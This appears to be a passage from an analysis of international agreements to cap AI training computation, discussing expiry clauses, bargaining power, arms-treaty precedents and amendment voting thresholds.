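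A ban works for cautious founders only if the leader can't leave. With an outside option of 60, the leader would leave rather than accept a ban, and the partners would be back in the second row. The same is true of the first row once the leader's outside option exceeds 46. A harsh default therefore strengthens the partners only to the extent that they can also make leaving unattractive.

Finke's proposed agreement to limit training computation would expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because the limits would lapse without a deal, the government that expected to do best without them would gain bargaining power. It could reject conditions it disliked after five years, and again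 two years later if the parties extended the agreement.

Finke wants the parties themselves to approve the conditions because they differ in how much they fear AI, and a new organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict for some of them. If unanimous approval seemed unlikely, a subset of the parties could decide instead. That would stop one holdout from ending the agreement, but the founders would have to choose the subset years before they knew who would lead.

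Finke acknowledges that fixed expiry dates have other drawbacks. Developers that expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand, and everyone with a stake knows when to lobby. Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for being easy to verify and having good precedents, but poorly for tracking whether AI has become safe to develop.

Arms treaties show some of the same difficulties. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended by no more than five years. The United States and Russia agreed to extend it only days before it would have lapsed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued past its initial period, but any signatory could end it for everyone by giving notice, which Japan did.

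Founders who wanted a deadline without giving power to the most impatient or the most cautious member could keep D and P in force and lower the amendment threshold instead. For example, loosening D or P might take nine votes for the first five years. After that, a conference held for the purpose could loosen them with six votes, confirmed by a second vote a year later. No member could gain by letting the conference fail, because D and P would stay as they were, and two members could no longer block a change that most of the others still wanted. The lower amendment threshold should apply only to D and P. If it also covered the distribution of votes, six members could use the conference to take away the votes of the other four.
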